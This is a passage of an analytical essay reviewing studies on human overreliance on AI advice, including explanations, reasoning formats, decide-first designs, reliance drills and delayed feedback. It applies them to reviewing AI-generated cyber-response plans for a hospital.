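Relying on claims about an adviser's testing can mislead people. In the aircraft experiments, the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the ones still in training. The cadets' response to these labels was reasonable given what they knew, but it gained them nothing. A cyber commander faces the same problem if a supplier advertises 95% accuracy on simulated networks, since the figure may not hold against a real attacker with new methods.

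The war-college officers' preference for some human control should also carry over to cyber operations, because it is consistent with Whyte's finding that officials hesitated when AI was in charge and behaved normally when it assisted. But a person in charge may still miss a bad plan.

It is less certain that the benefit of explanations carries over to cyber operations. The soldiers were less reluctant to act on AI advice when they had more detail about the intelligence behind a strike. In a cyber operation, the language model that wrote the plan may also write the explanation, and it can repeat the plan's mistake convincingly. If the plan calls for the hospital to disconnect the wrong machines, a director who was rightly reluctant might approve it after reading the explanation.

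## What makes people check an AI plan more carefully?

If an explanation can lead a director to approve a bad plan he was right to doubt, giving him more to read may not make him more careful. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups remedies for overreliance by what they aim to change. Some, such as having people decide before they see the AI's advice, push users to weigh the evidence themselves. Others, such as explanations and confidence scores, help users understand the AI and judge how reliable it is.

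An analyst has reason to check a plan when she expects the benefit to outweigh the effort, so a remedy for too little checking has to raise the expected benefit or reduce the effort. A good explanation should make errors easier to find or checks quicker. Practice on plans with planted mistakes should correct the estimates of analysts who have come to underestimate how often the tool is wrong.

### Explanations

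*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Suppose an AI tool recommends disconnecting a hospital because an administrator's account logged in from abroad at 1:40 a.m., and it links to the log entry. An analyst can check that in a minute. If the only explanation is that "the activity is consistent with stolen credentials", she has to investigate from scratch.

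Many explanations probably don't make people check an AI's advice more carefully. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestion and some without. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than the control group, whether the suggestion came alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. When it came alone, tutors got 66% of those questions wrong and online workers 76%, so expertise helped only modestly.

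Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked at why explanations might backfire. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and gave them advice from an AI. The researchers had tampered with the AI's input so that it was right half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their judgments were right.

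On average, participants made 0.6 good switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and 1.0 bad switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Afterwards they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who found it more transparent made more switches of both kinds, and the estimated effects were almost identical (0.174 for good switches and 0.173 for bad ones). The figure for bad switches has three parts:

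$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} = 0.173$$

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent followed fewer wrong recommendations. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and people with those beliefs followed more wrong recommendations. None of these three associations was significant for good switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency increases reliance more readily than it corrects mistaken beliefs.

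That goes a little further than the data support, since the overall link with good switches was just as strong. A safer reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations may not have caused this. The researchers randomised who saw them, and seeing them had a correlation of 0.105 with bad switches and 0.039 with good ones, neither significant in a sample of 200. The ratings also came after the task, so people who had switched often may have rated the AI highly to justify switching.

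The link with responsibility may matter more for cyber plans, where several people share a decision and each can assume that someone else, or the software, is responsible for it. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify a change of mind. They tested neither idea, and their study involved pricing a car, which has much lower stakes than disconnecting a hospital. The stakes were higher in the Israeli strike experiments, where more detail also made soldiers more willing to act on AI advice.

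### How the reasoning is laid out

Readers can miss a mistake because of how an explanation is laid out, even when it contains all the evidence of that mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 students an AI's reasoning in six formats: a direct answer, step-by-step work, a plan followed by its execution, a breakdown into smaller questions, a vote among several attempts, and a template adapted from earlier problems.

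The problems were arithmetic, logic and factual questions that the AI had answered correctly in every format. The researchers planted one error in some of the reasoning, then asked students which step, if any, was wrong. Students could also say that they could not tell.

| | Plan first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning that students flagged | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Flawed reasoning that students flagged | 23 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
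| Right step chosen, among students who named a step in flawed reasoning | 12 of 21 | 21 of 22 |
| Students who found the format most helpful overall | 13 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

The first row shows false-alarm rates. A false alarm means that a student read reasoning with no planted error and either named a faulty step or answered "I cannot determine". This is excessive suspicion, which is closer to underreliance than to overreliance. Overreliance would mean missing a planted error, which one student did with the plan-first format and two did with step-by-step reasoning. The difference in false alarms, five against two, could easily be chance (p is about 0.42).

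The third row is stronger evidence (p is about 0.004, before correcting for the number of formats compared). Students nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but with the plan-first format, only slightly more than half of those who named a step chose the right one. An analyst might likewise change a sound instruction and leave the bad one in place. However, the planted errors may have differed between formats. Of the 12 students who found the faulty step in plan-first reasoning, none identified the intended type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for step-by-step reasoning.

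Students said they would be most inclined to verify a response when it gave a direct answer, so visible reasoning may reassure people enough that they skip the check it was meant to help with. The students had been asked to look for errors in short puzzles, so we can infer little from their high detection rate about how well a tired analyst would catch errors in a 20-step plan that she expects to be sound.

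### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. An analyst might have to record her own decision before seeing the tool's recommendation, wait a while for it, or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in 2021. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that users gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most.

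Ashktorab and colleagues' own study, first released in 2024, was less encouraging. In it, 34 people each used a language model to write answers to eight staff questions. The study tested designs such as having users write their own answer first. These designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from false AI text, although a study this small could miss a moderate benefit. Some users who had written a correct answer added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. The same could happen with a cyber plan, because people can combine options. An analyst who has correctly decided to isolate two computers might also follow the tool's instruction to disconnect a scanner, to be safe.

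Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three designs meant to force more careful thinking failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first may also take too much time when the plan is long, since the analyst would have to draft her own plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested short questions asked after the plan appears. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to name the assumptions behind at least one step. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group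 answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had no question to answer. The paper's claim that the assumptions question reduces overreliance therefore rests on a comparison with the what-if question, which may itself have increased overreliance.

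A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even this, with the lowest accuracy in the assumptions group and the highest in the what-if group. However, it exactly reverses the unadjusted order of all four groups, and it also makes the flawed tasks look easier to judge than the sound ones, instead of harder. A model that counted wrong answers as right would produce this pattern. If that happened, the adjusted analysis supports the assumptions question, even compared with asking no question (p = 0.002). Until someone checks, the assumptions question is promising but unproven.

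Writing down a plan's assumptions would suit cyber plans well. For example, a plan to cut off a hospital assumes that the intruder has no other way in, and an analyst who has written that down knows to check for other routes.

The closest evidence from cyber work is the dissertation on military cyber-intelligence, in which adversarial questioning of the AI's output raised accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a stricter proposal, under which radiologists would read a scan unaided and write down their impression before seeing the AI's. They would also train on common AI failures and on cases where humans and AI disagree.

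### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing people while they work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI tool's advice worse and records whether the user notices. Companies already do something similar when they send staff fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues explain how to run a drill and argue for its use, but they don't report a trial.

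One definition of overreliance, narrower than the one most researchers use, is following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. To show overreliance in this sense, a hospital has to establish that its analysts could have avoided the mistake without the tool.

Suppose the hospital builds a drill from an old incident where an intruder used a contractor's password to reach two office computers. The sound plan is to isolate both computers and reset the password. The drill's plan replaces one of the computers with a medical scanner that the intruder never touched. Anyone who opens the logs can see the mistake. Before using the case, the hospital gives the logs to five analysts who work without the tool, and keeps the case only if at least four of them name the right machines.

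To keep the drill safe, the organisers run it on a copy of the network, so that approving the plan cannot disconnect a real scanner. They schedule no drills during a real incident, and the shift leader can cancel a drill at any time. Hunter and colleagues would never run a live drill in nuclear command, where misleading the user is always too dangerous. The same caution should apply to real plans that could cut off a whole hospital.

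The analyst then receives the drill plan among several sound ones. She passes if she reports the scanner or removes it from the plan. If she approves the plan unchanged, the organisers stop the drill, tell her about the mistake and ask what she checked. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning and moving to training if the problem continues. If many people fail, the hospital should look at the tool or the workload before blaming individuals.

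Hunter and colleagues accept that drills could push people into underreliance, so the hospital should also count the sound plans that analysts reject.

A single drill is weak evidence of an analyst's skill, since an analyst who catches 80% of flaws will still fail one drill in five. If 12 analysts each do four drills and miss 12 of the 48 flaws, the team's miss rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 39%. These results are precise enough to show that the team has a problem, but not to rank its members.

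Drills might also work by making errors more common in the plans the analyst sees. If one real plan in 100 is flawed and the hospital adds two drills for every 100 plans, the share of flawed plans she sees rises from 1% to about 3%, which gives her more reason to check each one. But she may learn to look mainly for the kind of mistake the organisers tend to plant. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff who always expect a trick may become anxious, or turn to AI tools their employer does not monitor.

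### Learning from outcomes

Analysts in a drill learn quickly and with certainty whether a plan was good, which seldom happens in real operations. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that without timely feedback, people cannot tell whether advice was correct or whether withheld advice would have helped. The second problem affects AI planners such as Hammar and colleagues' system, which withholds advice when its predictions disagree too much.

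People may also learn the wrong lesson from late feedback. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval game in which they commanded five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend their carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players played six games of up to seven decisions each, had 30 seconds per decision, and saw a final score after each game.

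The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack did. Yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were much less likely to switch after a good game. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser.

The interpretation is plausible, but it is inferred from the players' moves. The researchers also asked players what they thought of each adviser, but did not analyse the answers. Players who had defended as the defensive adviser recommended also often changed their defence after a bad game, so at least some of them responded to the real problem. Because every player received feedback on the same schedule, the experiment cannot show that the delay caused the misplaced blame. A running score on the screen also gave players some idea of the result before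 the end.

Blame is even harder to assign after a cyber operation. Suppose the hospital uses one tool to estimate which computers an intruder controls and another to choose the response. The analyst isolates five computers, but three weeks later an intruder is in the network again. The first tool may have missed a sixth computer, the second may have reconnected the five too soon, or a different intruder may have bought the same stolen password. If the director blames the second tool when the first was at fault, staff will start overriding sound plans, and the next response will still be based on the same incomplete list of computers.

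Parakh and Feigh suggest interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the result. The hospital could start by recording each tool's claims before anyone acts on them. If the first tool lists five compromised computers and investigators later find six, the hospital can attribute that error to the tool, however the operation ended. These records would help separate mistakes that evidence can settle from those it can't, though they wouldn't show what would have happened if the hospital had waited.

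### What checking costs in speed

People use AI planners partly for their speed. Even with three minutes added to answer a question about assumptions, the software in the US Air Force's DASH-2 trial would have been about five times faster than the human planners. But a hospital that gets 200 alerts in a shift would need ten hours to answer the question for all of them, so it can't ask it every time.

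A remedy that delays each plan by $t$ minutes is worth using if

$$q\,g\,L > c\,t + (1-q)\,f\,M,$$

where $q$ is the probability that a plan is flawed, $L$ the loss from following a flawed plan, $g$ the extra share of flawed plans the remedy catches, $c$ the cost of each minute's delay, $f$ the extra share of sound plans that people wrongly reject because of it, and $M$ the cost of each such rejection.

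Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, and each flawed plan that gets through wastes five hours of work. When asked the three-minute question, people catch an extra 30% of flawed plans, which saves an average of 9 minutes per plan. They also reject an extra 2% of sound plans, and each of those rejections wastes an hour, or about 1 minute when averaged over all plans. The question is therefore worth asking for a routine alert, where a minute's delay takes up a minute of the analyst's time, but not when malware is spreading and each minute adds ten minutes of repairs.

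But the plans people approve in an emergency are often drastic. If wrongly disconnecting the hospital would mean 50 hours of lost work instead of five, asking the question saves 90 minutes on average, so it is worth doing even while the malware spreads. The harm a wrong plan would do therefore matters as much as the speed of the attack.

The remedies also take up time at different points. The estimates below are rough judgments based on how each one works.

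| Remedy | Time during an incident | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with links to the evidence | Reading time, which quicker checks may repay | Any plan the analyst can verify herself |
| Step-by-step layout | Little beyond reading | Long plans |
| Own decision first | Several minutes | Actions that could affect patients |
| Question about assumptions | A few minutes | Drastic plans under time pressure |
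| Reliance drills | None, but staff time on quiet days | Teams that rarely see a flawed plan |
| Scoring each tool's past claims | None, but investigators' time afterwards | Tools in regular use |

The hospital can also make delay less harmful. The automated first responses that Booker and Musman suggest would reduce $c$, provided that staff can easily reverse them. If the tool immediately isolates a few office computers, the analyst has time to check the logs for a second way in before she recommends cutting off the whole hospital, and the director has time to phone the wards.
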